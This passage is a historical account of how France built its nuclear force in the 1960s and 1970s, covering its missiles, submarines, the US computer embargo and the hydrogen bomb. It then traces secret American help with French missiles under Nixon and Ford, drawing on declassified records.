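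Foreign help with the bomber continued after that. When better Soviet air defences forced the Mirage IV to switch to low-level attack, France tested new jamming equipment by flying over British and American ranges that imitated Soviet radars and missiles.

### The silo missiles on the Albion plateau

France had little experience with long-range missiles and lacked a guidance system for them. Inertial guidance uses gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the missile to track its movement, so it needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam. Mounier-Kuhn (2013) records in *Les supercalculateurs* that the United States refused to transfer such a system in 1958–59.

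According to Pelopidas and Philippe, Guillaumat kept seeking American help with a missile modelled on the solid-fuelled Polaris until at least January 1960, when he concluded, "It is time we become conscious that there will be no American help." Although he had sought this help almost three years before Kennedy offered France the finished missile, de Gaulle later said that France had never asked.

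The French companies SAGEM and SFENA then built the guidance unit for the silo missile, the S2. Despite the refusal to transfer a complete system, they were able to use American patents and practical know-how from American engineers. The engineers had trouble aligning the unit at launch, so the missile could fly only within 60 degrees either side of a fixed direction. France pointed it at the Soviet Union, though de Gaulle had said that French weapons should be able to strike in any direction.

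In July 1963 American intelligence agencies estimated that France was probably not planning a land-based intermediate-range missile. Richelson's collection shows that new information had drastically changed their view by April 1964. France began deploying the missiles in 1971 on the Plateau d'Albion, in the south of the country, and British intelligence had counted 18 silos by 1972.

The defence ministry chose a cautious warhead for them. Pierre Billaud directed Limeil, the DAM's main design centre, from 1962 to 1966. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (2008), written with the physicist Venance Journé, he recalls that his team proposed a boosted warhead, a fission bomb that a little fusion fuel makes more powerful. The ministry preferred an unboosted one. Billaud and Journé write that the ministry picked the less innovative solution every time it had a choice.

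Pelopidas and Philippe think that France may have wasted resources by building air, land and sea forces at once. They report that de Gaulle called two of the three superfluous, but work on all three continued. The parallel work slowed France down, regardless of what the United States did, because the same weapons laboratories had to produce a different warhead for each force.

### The first missile submarine

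France began building its first missile submarine, the *Redoutable*, in 1963. Under a 1959 agreement, the United States supplied enriched uranium for the land-based prototype of the submarine's reactor.

In June 1964, two months after NSAM 294, France asked for another 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under that agreement. The US Atomic Energy Commission advised that the amount was marginal to the French programme, and Rusk thought that refusing it would cause France "only minor technical inconvenience". But the United States had made a commitment and had already made deliveries. A refusal would have looked like breaking that commitment and would have implied that France no longer contributed to the common defence. Rusk urged Bundy to approve the request quickly.

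The Commission was judging only this batch. The earlier deliveries probably mattered more, because France had no highly enriched uranium of its own until about 1967, four years after work on the *Redoutable* began. With American fuel, French engineers could work on the reactor without waiting for Pierrelatte. The United States thus sped up the development of France's missile submarines, the part of its force hardest for an enemy to destroy. It was keeping a promise made before de Gaulle's quarrels with Kennedy.

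The submarines' warhead caused more trouble. When planning began in 1961, the DAM wanted to develop a hydrogen bomb. The armed forces refused and asked for a 300-kiloton fission weapon. De Gaulle confirmed their choice on 6 May 1963 and raised the yield to 500 kilotons. Limeil designed a boosted warhead with a large amount of enriched uranium, which Billaud and Journé describe as bulky, hard to fit into the missile and seriously unsafe. The submarines entered service from 1972 with boosted warheads and did not receive thermonuclear ones until 1976.

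### The computer embargo

Weapon designers use computers to predict how a device will behave before they test it. The DAM ran the calculations for the first French bomb on early computers from the French company Bull, according to CEA (2018). By 1965 Limeil was using an IBM Stretch, one of the most powerful American machines of its time.

In 1964 Control Data and IBM announced much faster computers, and the CEA was interested. Rusk found the proposed sale of two computers harder to judge than the uranium. The United States had not promised to supply them, but blocking the sale meant interfering in ordinary trade, and he could not yet say how much the computers would help the weapons programme. In May 1965 Washington refused an export licence.

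The French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise in October 1966 under which the civil side of the CEA could buy large American computers but the DAM could not. Mounier-Kuhn records that the civil side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360-91 in 1968. Because the CEA ran both civil and military research, the arrangement relied heavily on French good faith.

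Fowler based the rule against advanced computers for French weapon design partly on the 1963 test ban treaty, whose members had promised not to help anyone carry out the tests it prohibited. Two American officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, reviewed the matter in 1975 and saw "little basis" for reading the treaty that way (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*). They thought NSAM 294 gave Fowler much stronger grounds. The rule was still in force when they wrote.

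In 1966 de Gaulle's government also launched the Plan Calcul to create a French computer industry that could compete with the American giants. Mounier-Kuhn describes its goal as a range of medium-sized business computers and its plans for a large scientific one as very vague. The plan did not replace the machines that Washington had refused. According to *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, the CEA would not settle for French computers and insisted on the most powerful machines available, whoever made them. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country in Europe.

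*Plan Calcul* (2022) finds that the government hoped to set up an ordinary industry but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. TIME reported that France gave up after nearly nine years and approved a merger between its national computer company and the French subsidiary of the American firm Honeywell.

### The hydrogen bomb

France took longer than any other nuclear power to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, according to the dates Billaud and Journé give.

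| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 12 August 1953 | 4 years |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

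Billaud and Journé blame French priorities for the delay in developing a hydrogen bomb. Until 1966 the defence ministry refused to pay for thermonuclear research. The Algerian war was expensive, and the armed forces wanted simpler warheads for the weapons they had already ordered. De Gaulle was in no hurry either. When Peyrefitte asked him in July 1962 whether 1970 was rather late for a hydrogen bomb, he replied that such things take a lot of time.

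De Gaulle changed his mind when he realised China might have a hydrogen bomb before France. In January 1966 he told Peyrefitte, now the research minister, that he wanted a test by 1968 at the latest. He believed his successors would give in to opposition at home and abroad and never finish the work, but would not dare to stop once France had exploded a hydrogen bomb.

De Gaulle visited Limeil on 27 January 1966. Billaud told him that a usable weapon would take at least four years, and he would not promise a date for a first test. In the car back to Paris, de Gaulle asked whether capable people couldn't be hired. Billaud lost his post within months. His successor at Limeil knew little nuclear physics, and the director of the DAM worked under constant threat of dismissal.

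In the scientists' early designs, the fusion fuel sat right next to the fission explosive, heated up too quickly and hardly burned. In late 1965 Billaud suggested compressing the fuel first and heating it afterwards, but his colleagues were not convinced. He set out the proposal in a long report in January 1967. In April Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, worked out that radiation from a separate fission stage could carry the energy to the fuel and compress it. The Americans Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found the same principle in 1951.

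Carayol's colleagues did almost nothing with his idea. He was a reserved man who wrote a very short note about it and did not promote it. Luc Dagens, who led the theoretical work, said that the idea must work but carried on with his own large and inefficient designs. Billaud admits that he hesitated too. At a meeting on 4–5 September 1967, the DAM scheduled three devices for the following summer, two based on Dagens's designs and one on Carayol's idea.

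Two weeks later a hint arrived from Britain. Sir William Cook, who had directed British thermonuclear research in the 1950s, had been talking at embassy parties to André Thoulouze, the French military attaché in London, and had already told him that the French should look for something simpler. On 19 September Thoulouze brought a short piece of technical information from Cook to Paris. Bonnet recognised that it matched Carayol's design, and two days later the DAM devoted its whole test programme to that design. Without Carayol's earlier work, the French would have found the information hard to understand or trust.

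On 24 August 1968 France exploded its first hydrogen bomb over the Pacific. The device hung from a balloon and yielded 2.6 megatons, according to The National Interest's *The Story of How France Built Nuclear Weapons*. A second test succeeded on 8 September.

Billaud estimates that Cook's hint saved "one or two months", since Carayol's device was already on the schedule and he expects that further calculations would soon have exposed the weakness of Dagens's. That estimate may be too low. Billaud also suspects that without the hint, the DAM would have begun with a smaller trial device to check the principle, and he assumes that the full-scale bombs would have been ready to follow. If they had missed the summer of 1968, they could have had to wait until May 1970, when the next French tests in his account took place. De Gaulle left office in 1969, so without the hint France might not have tested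 a hydrogen bomb while he was president.

Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that Cook acted with the approval of the British authorities, who hoped to bargain over entry to the Common Market. Macmillan had considered a similar trade in January 1963. De Gaulle had not asked for the help, and the minister who told him about it said he "almost had a stroke". If the British did expect something in return, they did not get it, because de Gaulle blocked their entry again in November 1967.

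French scientists still disagree about who deserves the credit. The publisher of Robert Dautray's *Memoirs* (2007) presents the physicist as the only major French scientist to answer de Gaulle's appeal for nuclear arms, and The National Interest calls him the team's leader. Billaud and Journé reply that he joined the DAM only in May 1967 and contributed nothing for five months. They say he later became the only link to Cook and the main link to the minister, who therefore thought Dautray was in charge. In October 1968 a new minister, Robert Galley, privately named Dagens, Carayol and Billaud as the three main scientists behind the success. Billaud clearly gains credit from this version, but he admits his own mistakes, and two colleagues who followed the discussions at Limeil agree with his account of Carayol's role.

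### What American denial delayed

The computer embargo probably had little effect on the hydrogen bomb. In June 1965, a month after Washington refused the licence, the head of Limeil's fusion branch demanded all the available computing power to write a new program. Billaud refused because he thought the problem was a lack of ideas, and he eventually removed him. The 1967 breakthrough began with results from the computers Limeil already had. An engineer noticed an effect he could not explain, and his colleagues worked out that radiation was compressing the material. Faster computers would have let the team try more designs, which might have brought the discovery forward somewhat.

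China, which also had no American help, tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic test because it had worked on one from the start. France found the principle of the hydrogen bomb within about fifteen months of de Gaulle's order. An American design would have saved time, but France lost more by not making the hydrogen bomb a priority before 1966.

The American refusal to help had a clearer effect on missiles and enriched uranium. Without American guidance technology or a Polaris-type design, France had no ballistic missiles in service until 1971, and for seven years its strategic force consisted only of bombers. It also had to build its own enrichment plant, which cost three times the original budget. These refusals date from 1958 to 1960, well before NSAM 294. By 1964 French companies and laboratories were already working on substitutes, and the directive could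 not undo what they had learned.

France designed and built its own weapons, but it bought or borrowed abroad whenever it could. Billaud and Journé go too far when they write that France received no foreign help with its nuclear force before the 1970s, apart from an American mission in 1958 that helped it analyse its first tests. Their own article describes Cook's hint and the American computers at Limeil, and the tankers and reactor fuel also came from the United States.

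NSAM 294, Johnson's directive, became a bigger obstacle once France had its own missiles to improve. In February 1970, Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard sent the White House a report on what prevented the United States from helping with French ballistic missiles (*Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger*, 1970). The Pentagon identified the directive as the main policy restriction, and a president could change it without Congress.

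## Secret American help with French missiles, 1969–1976

Johnson and de Gaulle left office in the first half of 1969. Their successors, Richard Nixon and Georges Pompidou, wanted better relations, and within two years Nixon had approved secret help for the French missile force, which Johnson had tried to hold back. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the programme in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1989, after interviewing former officials. He thought it had begun in 1973, but declassified papers collected by the researcher William Burr put the start in 1970–71, according to History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011).

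### The request and the directives

In April 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the British defence minister, Denis Healey, that France had not asked for American help. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *French Nuclear History* records that the two men agreed to inform each other if France did ask.

In December 1969, France asked the Pentagon directly for technical help with its ballistic missiles, according to Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011). John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, proposed a meeting with the French armaments minister. Packard's report on NSAM 294 followed in February 1970.

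Pompidou visited the United States in February 1970. On 24 February Nixon told him that their countries shared the same goals and should find ways to cooperate, even though France wanted to stay independent of NATO. Pompidou pointed to the differences in their military and nuclear capabilities, and Nixon acknowledged that talks on the subject would have to be highly secret. The French analyst Tertrais (2011), in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, dates the turning point to 1970, when Nixon made a strategic decision to help.

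France had left NATO's integrated command in 1966, and in 1969–70 the American embassy in Paris presented missile help as a way to bring French forces back in practice, if not in name. In *French Connection*, a 1976 Pentagon memorandum, Eugene McAuliffe recalled that the embassy also hoped to gain closer strategic cooperation than before France left.

It took more than a year to turn the request into a policy. A White House study of December 1970, summarised in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of the National Security Council Staff* (1970), set out three approaches: dealing with France alone, working through NATO, or encouraging an Anglo-French or European arrangement. In *Interim Report on NSSM 100* (1971), Kissinger's aide for Europe, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, complained that an early version did not properly consider what the United States wanted in Europe in the 1970s. By March he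 was recommending "a minimal response" in *Decisions on Military Cooperation with France* (1971). On 25 March, in *Military Cooperation with France* (1971), Kissinger gave Nixon the options on computers, missiles and nuclear safety, and suggested limited help with computers and missiles.

Nixon issued his decisions four days later. National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 103 allowed France to import more powerful computers and offered limited technical help with its missiles. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971), the help was not to endanger American security or "provide France with a distinct new capability". Nixon now allowed the kind of help that Johnson's directive had ruled out, as long as it only improved what France already had. A companion directive, NSDM 104, covered nuclear safety.

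The secret began to leak almost at once. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *Follow-up on Military Cooperation with France*, reported to Kissinger that by 8 April someone had told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the offer, before the State Department had told the French. Officials also debated whether to tell the British, and by December they had decided to. Eliot (1971), in *Briefing the British Regarding Our Special Defense Programs with the French*, forwarded information on the programme for the Foreign Office in London.

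American officials agreed on ground rules with a French delegation in Paris in July 1971. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird informed Kissinger of this in *Summary of Agreement for US Assistance to French Missile Program* (1971). In November, Foster reached an agreement with Jean Blancard, who was in charge of armaments at the French defence ministry. Their agreement limited American help to existing missiles. In Foster's words, the help could "not be directed at developing the next generation".

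In July 1973 Blancard described the working rules to Kissinger, according to the US State Department record of the meeting. Every request passed through one contact person in each country. French engineers could meet people from American government laboratories but never from a company such as Lockheed. Foster gave information only in reply to French questions, so the French had to find a fault before they could ask how to fix it, and they had to describe their own missiles in some detail to get a useful answer.

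Exchanges on nuclear safety accompanied the missile programme. Foster set out procedures for them in a letter, the text of which Rogers (1971) sent to the Paris embassy in *Military Relations with France*. The safety talks began later than the missile talks because the administration had to brief the Joint Committee first. According to a summary by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the American specialists were impressed that French safety practice was on a par with their own. The French used the safety talks to press for more help with missiles.

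### What the Americans fixed

Foster reviewed the results for the French on 31 August 1973, at a secret meeting in San Clemente, California. His list, in the US State Department record, consists mostly of ordinary engineering faults:

- **Propellant.** The solid fuel in a rocket has to stick firmly to the casing, because a gap can let it burn in the wrong place. The Americans helped French technicians bond the two together.
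- **Gyroscopes.** The navigation gyroscopes were unreliable. If one drifted, the submarine had to surface and take its position from the stars, where an enemy could find it. Foster thought this was fixed.
- **Nitrogen tanks.** The high-pressure tanks were corroding. Foster said that this was fixed too.
- **Accidental launch.** The French worried about the safety of a missile inside the submarine. The Americans had had the same worry, and Foster believed the problem had gone away.
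- **Connectors and hydraulics.** The exchanges had helped with faults in the electrical connectors and hydraulic systems.

Laird had earlier given Nixon a similar list, which also included ignition safety, materials, testing and quality control. Foster and Laird were describing their own programme, so they had reason to speak well of it. But Blancard had told Kissinger in July that the answers were "extremely useful", and the French kept asking for more. The repairs made it more likely that the submarines could stay hidden and that the missiles would work, though they did not give France a new kind of weapon.

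The Americans had made the least progress on hardening, the protection of missiles and warheads against nearby nuclear explosions. Foster said this work had only just begun and was much more difficult because it required special tests for each suspected weakness.

### The French ask for more

In the summer and autumn of 1972 the French asked for help with hardening re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) and with penetration aids, and for information about Soviet missile defences. All three requests went beyond the agreed limits. Early in 1973 Laird wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that the Pentagon had gone about as far as it could under the existing rules and that only Nixon could decide how much further to go.

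Laird saw three possible long-term policies. The United States could keep favouring Britain while making some gestures to France, give the two countries roughly equal help, or help both on condition that they developed their forces together. The last would need new legislation. Laird recommended four small steps until Nixon chose a policy. Kissinger authorised them on 9 March 1973 in *US Assistance to the French Missile Program*. France could receive information on simulators, which imitate some effects of a nuclear explosion, and buy small ones. It could also learn general techniques for hardening missiles and silos, and receive information on Soviet missile defences.

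Nixon made a broader offer when he met Pompidou in Reykjavik on 1 June. According to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, he said that independent French and British forces were in America's interest and that his offer carried no "political price". Pompidou agreed to send experts to Washington.

The French armed forces minister, Robert Galley, came with Blancard on 27 July. In *Supplementary Checklist for Meeting with French Defense Minister*, Sonnenfeldt (1973) advised Kissinger to stress that no president could be more sympathetic to French needs. Galley wanted French missiles and warheads to reach the technology of Poseidon, the American successor to Polaris, within a year and a half. Without help, he said, France would not reach the American level of 1969 until 1982, and by then Soviet defences would have made its weapons obsolete.

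Galley wanted American knowledge to help France build its own missiles faster; he did not want to buy Poseidon. He suggested changing the word "existing" in the Foster–Blancard agreement to "in project", so that it would cover help with French systems still being designed.

Buying from the United States had left Britain without some of the knowledge that Galley already had. He told the Americans that France could not usefully discuss re-entry with the British because they did not understand the technology. When Kissinger asked why, James Schlesinger, the new defence secretary, explained that the British had never had to solve the problem because they bought their re-entry vehicles from Lockheed. Galley admitted that Britain was five or six years ahead in nuclear weapon technology.

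Both governments had reasons to keep the talks secret. Galley said that only five people in France, including his wife, knew where he was, and that Pompidou would deny everything if the talks became public. Kissinger warned that most American officials would be horrified to learn of the meeting, because they had generally felt that France should suffer for leaving NATO. Neither country's ambassador knew about the meeting.

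### San Clemente

At the end of August Galley stopped in California on his way home from Tahiti and met Kissinger on the patio of Kissinger's office. Blancard, Foster, Sonnenfeldt and a few others were also there. If the press found out, Kissinger planned to say that Galley's plane had landed nearby because another airfield was closed, and that Galley had come by to pay his respects.

Kissinger said he wanted to intensify the exchanges. The Americans would discuss France's strategic objectives, say frankly what they thought was weak in its force, and help with projects that both sides agreed on. He also said France could use the underground nuclear test site in Nevada, once the administration had briefed a few members of Congress. Galley hoped that France would have the weapons by 1978 or 1979 instead of 1984, and would pay less for them.

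The longest technical discussion was about multiple warheads. Kissinger thought a force meant only to threaten cities needed MRV but perhaps not MIRV, whose main advantage was accuracy. Galley disagreed. He said MRV warheads follow similar paths, so defenders can work out where they are coming from and prepare. MIRV warheads arrive on different paths, which makes defence harder even if accuracy does not matter.

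Foster answered that an attacker could hide each warhead in a cloud of chaff and send empty clouds alongside it. The defenders would then have to shoot at everything, whether the warheads were MRV or MIRV. MIRV added the ability to send one of the warheads to another city. Galley still wanted each missile to be as hard to stop as possible because France would never have many. Blancard added that France could use no more than three MRV warheads on a missile, since its aim was so poor that additional warheads might miss even a large city. Kissinger proposed a joint numerical analysis, which the French could not do alone because they knew too little about Soviet defences.

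MIRV also raised a political problem. Kissinger expected the cooperation to become known sooner or later and wanted nothing in it that the administration could not defend. Giving France MIRV would harm American relations with the Soviet Union, though helping the French speed up their own design would do less damage. He did not refuse, but he hoped the French would decide they could do without it.

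Kissinger preferred to avoid anything that needed a vote in Congress. He said that intelligence, early-warning information and criticism of French plans did not need one, and that information was always easier to transfer than hardware. Blancard pointed out that the French were now asking about future missiles, which the 1971 agreement excluded. Foster replied that, as he understood Kissinger, a missile with multiple reentry vehicles and one with a single warhead counted as the same system, and that they could revise the agreement later if they had to.

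The French also had to hide the source of the information from their own engineers. Galley planned to present it as conclusions from France's latest tests, or to say that France had a good intelligence service. Sonnenfeldt joked that the Americans would have to catch a few French spies.

### Promises and delay

Kissinger had privately planned to give Galley much less than he seemed to be offering. On 9 August he told Schlesinger he wanted something that "makes Galley drool" but would give Galley only material to study for a while, according to a US State Department record. He wanted to lead the French on and gain leverage over them without their noticing.

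Eight days later Kissinger went over the presentation with Schlesinger and Foster. According to the State Department record, he called it "a totally cynical exercise" and said the French should get only "tidbits". He wanted them to come away thinking the Americans would help, without hearing a promise. Foster warned that however carefully he spoke, the French later treated his words as an implied commitment.

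Kissinger hoped to use France against European unity. He had declared 1973 the "Year of Europe" and wanted the European allies to sign a new declaration of common purpose, but they were starting to negotiate as a bloc. "We must break up the Europeans," he said, "and the French are essential." Schlesinger suggested using the Germans instead. Kissinger thought this would be dangerous because the Germans would use the role for nationalist purposes.

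He also wanted to pressure Britain. British officials had helped draft an American–Soviet agreement on preventing nuclear war, but he complained that they then would not defend it. The Office of the Historian quotes him as saying that if the British knew Washington had "another option, they might buck up".

On 5 September Kissinger told Schlesinger that the talks with Galley had gone well and that it was "better to drag it out". Schlesinger said they could give the French chaff "with no sweat", but Kissinger was not sure he would want anything from France before the spring. According to the US State Department record, he explained that the hope of getting ahead of the British would keep France from helping to unite Europe against the United States. Britain was then considering Poseidon missiles without MIRV. Kissinger thought he could sell Britain the mechanism for releasing the warheads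 and hold out the prospect of MIRV to the French for a few years, to keep the two countries level.

A meeting in Paris on 10 September produced a tentative agreement to cooperate in six areas: methods of analysing missile effectiveness, early warning, a review of French plans for MIRV, underground testing, penetration aids, and advice on warheads. Schlesinger went over the list with Galley in Washington on 24 September. A cover note by Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, shows that the Americans had already postponed the next meeting.

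Sonnenfeldt wanted to keep the Pentagon from moving faster than Kissinger. On the day of the Washington meeting, he recommended telling Schlesinger that the programme must be "totally controlled as to pace and scope" by Nixon and Kissinger. No meeting at any level could go ahead unless Scowcroft or Sonnenfeldt approved it. Kissinger agreed.

Relations then deteriorated as France and the United States disagreed over the Middle East war of October 1973. In February 1974 Kissinger called a conference in Washington to organise a joint response to the oil crisis, and France resisted. On 6 March Kissinger told Schlesinger, "I am convinced we must break the EC." According to the US State Department record, he proposed to concentrate pressure on the French and work with the British, although seven months earlier he had hoped to use France as a threat against Britain.

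By then the Americans had done nothing about any of the six new areas. In *Missile Cooperation With France*, a Pentagon memorandum from March 1974, John Walsh offered Schlesinger two ways to punish France. The United States could suspend the whole programme, or it could withhold the new help, continue the old for the time being, and warn the French that the old help could stop too. Walsh wrote that French engineers knew they had "but scratched the surface" of what the Americans could tell them, and that they had even suggested the Americans act as a design partner. He doubted that French politicians valued the help as much.

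Walsh preferred the warning because a complete break would let Gaullists say that the United States would not tolerate an independent France, and would leave Washington with no further threat to make. Schlesinger's military assistant, John Wickham, favoured suspension. Schlesinger marked no choice on the paper, but on 13 March the Pentagon was planning to hold off on new projects and "freeze/slow down" existing ones.

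### Ford's memorandum of June 1975

The freeze was still in place when Pompidou died in April 1974 and Nixon resigned in August. Their successors, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Gerald Ford, met in Martinique in December and agreed to expand the programme. In late January 1975 the French sent a long list of requests.

Ford and Kissinger still intended to move slowly. In early 1975 Kissinger told Ford that he wanted "to get something for it", and Ford mentioned help on energy. The French did not want the British to know. According to the US State Department record of the conversation, Kissinger suggested telling the British only about hardening and the security of command and control. On 8 February he told Schlesinger that they had to "dribble this out", so that they would seem willing to help without losing their hold over the French. Schlesinger agreed to spread the help over at least a year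 and to have all French requests go to the White House first.

In April, Jean-Laurens Delpech, now in charge of French armaments, complained about the delay. Sonnenfeldt told him that the White House was waiting for a detailed technical analysis (Sonnenfeldt, 1975, *Meeting with French on Missile Cooperation*).

The French list included warhead design, the vulnerability of French forces, nuclear tests in Nevada, and MRV for their next submarine missile, the M-4. In June, Kissinger advised Ford in *Cooperation Programs with the French* to leave out everything that required approval from Congress or risked exposing important American secrets. That still allowed help with most of the list. He added that the Americans could be "somewhat more forthcoming later" if relations with France justified it.

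Ford approved two documents. NSDM 299 dealt with nuclear safety and underground testing. For missiles, Kissinger preferred a less formal memorandum to Schlesinger because the subject was so sensitive. Ford, in *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, dated 23 June 1975, set these limits:

| Subject | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| New missiles, in particular the M-4 | Basic design, guidance, propellants, reliability, flight testing, and hardening of missiles and re-entry vehicles | No separate limit |
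| Multiple warheads | MRV release mechanisms, and other information needed to give Soviet defences a separate target for each re-entry vehicle | Anything France could apply to MIRV, including more flexible separation and targeting |
| Penetration aids | Information on the technology | Details that might reveal the characteristics of American systems in service |
| Soviet missile defences | An update of the 1973 briefing | Anything beyond changes in their basic characteristics since 1973 |
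| Soviet attack on French forces | Discussion of possible scenarios, including attacks on command and communications | No separate limit |
| Vulnerability of French missile forces | Information to help France assess it, and limited exchanges on quieter submarines, submarine tactics and stronger silos | Details of American anti-submarine warfare, American ability to destroy hardened targets, weaknesses of Soviet systems, and the procedures and weaknesses of American missiles |
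| Materials | Basic knowledge of how materials behave, related to nuclear weapon design | Restricted Data |
| Nevada Test Site | Nothing under this memorandum | Exposure of French re-entry vehicle parts and materials |

The Pentagon could disclose information classified up to Secret, but no Restricted Data. Excluding Restricted Data kept the missile programme outside the part of the Atomic Energy Act that would have required a new agreement to be put before Congress.

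Ford dropped the main restriction of 1971 by letting the United States help France with the M-4, a missile France did not yet have. Galley had asked for this kind of help in 1973. Ford also turned the San Clemente discussion into an engineering limit by allowing help with MRV but not with MIRV. The two technologies have much in common, so the officials who met the French had to judge which help counted as MRV and which as MIRV.

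### A slow programme

Schlesinger accepted Ford's limits but asked him to reconsider the ban on testing French materials in Nevada. The Pentagon already had samples and wanted to expose them in an underground explosion in October 1975, which would produce the kind of X-rays the French needed to study. It planned no similar test for at least five years. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*, he argued that the samples involved no Restricted Data, that France probably could not run such a test at its own site in the Pacific, and that Britain already received this service.

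Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger to let the Pentagon expose the samples in the October test but forbid it to tell the French, so that Washington could release the results later if it chose. Kissinger initialled his approval. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected the secret to be hard to keep, since the French needed only a yes or no on whether the material was good enough, and an eager official could easily pass that on.

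The White House also enforced its control over meetings. Ford had required the Pentagon to submit every agenda in advance and a record afterwards. When the Pentagon sent in the agenda for an October meeting and implied that it would go ahead unless it heard otherwise, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt drafted a formal approval to establish that the Pentagon needed one. They planned to withhold it until the Pentagon supplied papers they had requested more than a month earlier. Ford had also allowed limited exchanges on quieter submarines, but Schlesinger wanted to delay these as long as possible because the subject was so sensitive.

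On 1 August Giscard told Ford and Kissinger that the missile talks were going "very slowly". He asked for advice on submarines and MIRV and for help with solid fuel. Kissinger agreed that there was "footdragging", though he had asked for much of the delay himself.

Giscard also asked about the CDC-7600, a powerful Control Data computer that the French wanted for designing nuclear weapons. In 1974 Kissinger had told them he would look sympathetically on a request for one. The Pentagon had indicated there would be no problem, and the French had ordered one. IBM then protested, because American officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. When Control Data applied for an export licence in July 1975, officials at the State and Commerce departments and the energy research agency were reluctant to grant it. The only written policy they had was the embargo of the 1960s.

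Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered ending the embargo, making a single exception for Control Data, or approving one large computer and letting the French choose the maker. They preferred the last option because it would satisfy IBM. Other officials wanted France to sign the test ban treaty or restrict its nuclear exports in return, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that one computer would be enough to secure either concession. Kissinger rejected their recommendation to seek Ford's approval. He and Ford had told Giscard that the sale might be possible "in conjunction with a foreign policy success". In May 1976, just before Giscard's state visit, Kissinger signed a memorandum to Ford on the licence. The Office of the Historian notes that Ford marked no decision on it.

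### Rumsfeld's review

Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, used the same visit to question the whole programme. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, he suggested that withholding help might do more than giving it to bring France closer to NATO. Visible help for a country outside NATO's command could set a bad example to other members, and Communists might enter a future French government and learn American secrets. He also worried that French strategy relied on using nuclear weapons early, and that France might start a nuclear conflict. He recognised, however, that the French could eventually develop the technology themselves.

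Kissinger dismissed the memorandum as a "cover-your-ass operation" and told Ford that he had already committed himself at Martinique. Ford said his decision had been right. He refused to delay telling Giscard about the materials test, but was willing to consider future help "in connection with leverage". In June Scowcroft agreed to a review, and the 1975 rules stayed in force in the meantime.

The Pentagon suspended its discussions with the French, who complained to the White House. White House officials sent a Pentagon representative to Paris to restart the talks. McAuliffe, the assistant secretary for international security, warned Rumsfeld that the White House would keep making these decisions without the Pentagon unless the review was finished. On 2 November, the day Ford lost the presidential election, Rumsfeld reminded Scowcroft that the review was still pending. The State Department's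 historians found no final version of it.

### Why Washington helped

Kissinger gave the French different reasons for helping them than he gave his colleagues. He told Galley that a strong France served American interests, and that France would turn to neutralism if a major French military programme collapsed. With Schlesinger he talked about dividing the Europeans and worrying the British.

The reason he gave the French was probably sincere, because he repeated it in their absence to Schlesinger and Foster, who already knew what he was planning and whom he had no reason to mislead. At the meeting where he called the presentation cynical, he also said that if the French were going to build a deterrent "it ought to be good". He wanted their programme to be past its difficulties by 1976, since a failure before the next election might produce a neutralist government.

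A wish to divide Europe cannot explain why the programme started, because Nixon approved it in March 1971, two years before the quarrels over the Year of Europe. DefenceTalk, citing the declassified papers, reports that Nixon had concluded he could not stop the French force and should use it as leverage instead. American goals for that leverage kept changing. In 1969–70 the Paris embassy wanted France back in NATO's military structure, in 1973 Kissinger wanted to break up a European bloc, and in 1975 Ford wanted help on energy.

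Kissinger's delays show how much weight he gave to leverage. In the autumn of 1973 he postponed letting Schlesinger hand over chaff technology, although he believed that French missiles needed it. But even in March 1974, when he was angriest with France, the Pentagon planned to slow the existing work rather than cancel it. The best explanation is that he wanted the programme because he feared a French failure, and set its pace to gain leverage.

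The leverage produced modest results. Laird had advised tying any expansion of the missile help to progress on an American claim for the cost of moving U.S. forces out of France in 1966. France offered $100 million in late 1974, and Ford accepted shortly before he and Giscard agreed on more missile help at Martinique. This sequence fits Laird's advice but does not prove a bargain. France also made plans with NATO's commander for wartime cooperation, and with the United States for a supply line across France to American troops in Germany. In 1976 McAuliffe listed the settlement and both plans but could not say whether missile help had brought them about.

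Kissinger's larger plan failed. France led European resistance to him in early 1974, a few months after San Clemente, despite the prospect of American technology. As far as McAuliffe knew, the French had also not agreed to any joint planning for the use of nuclear weapons, which he considered the most logical thing to ask for in return for American help.

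## Negative guidance on French warheads

In 1973 the French asked for help with the warheads themselves, where American law was strictest. Information on warhead design was Restricted Data, and the US government could share it only under a formal agreement submitted to Congress, a step Kissinger wanted to avoid. American and French officials discussed a workaround they called negative guidance, in which American experts would review French designs and point out mistakes without revealing how American warheads worked.

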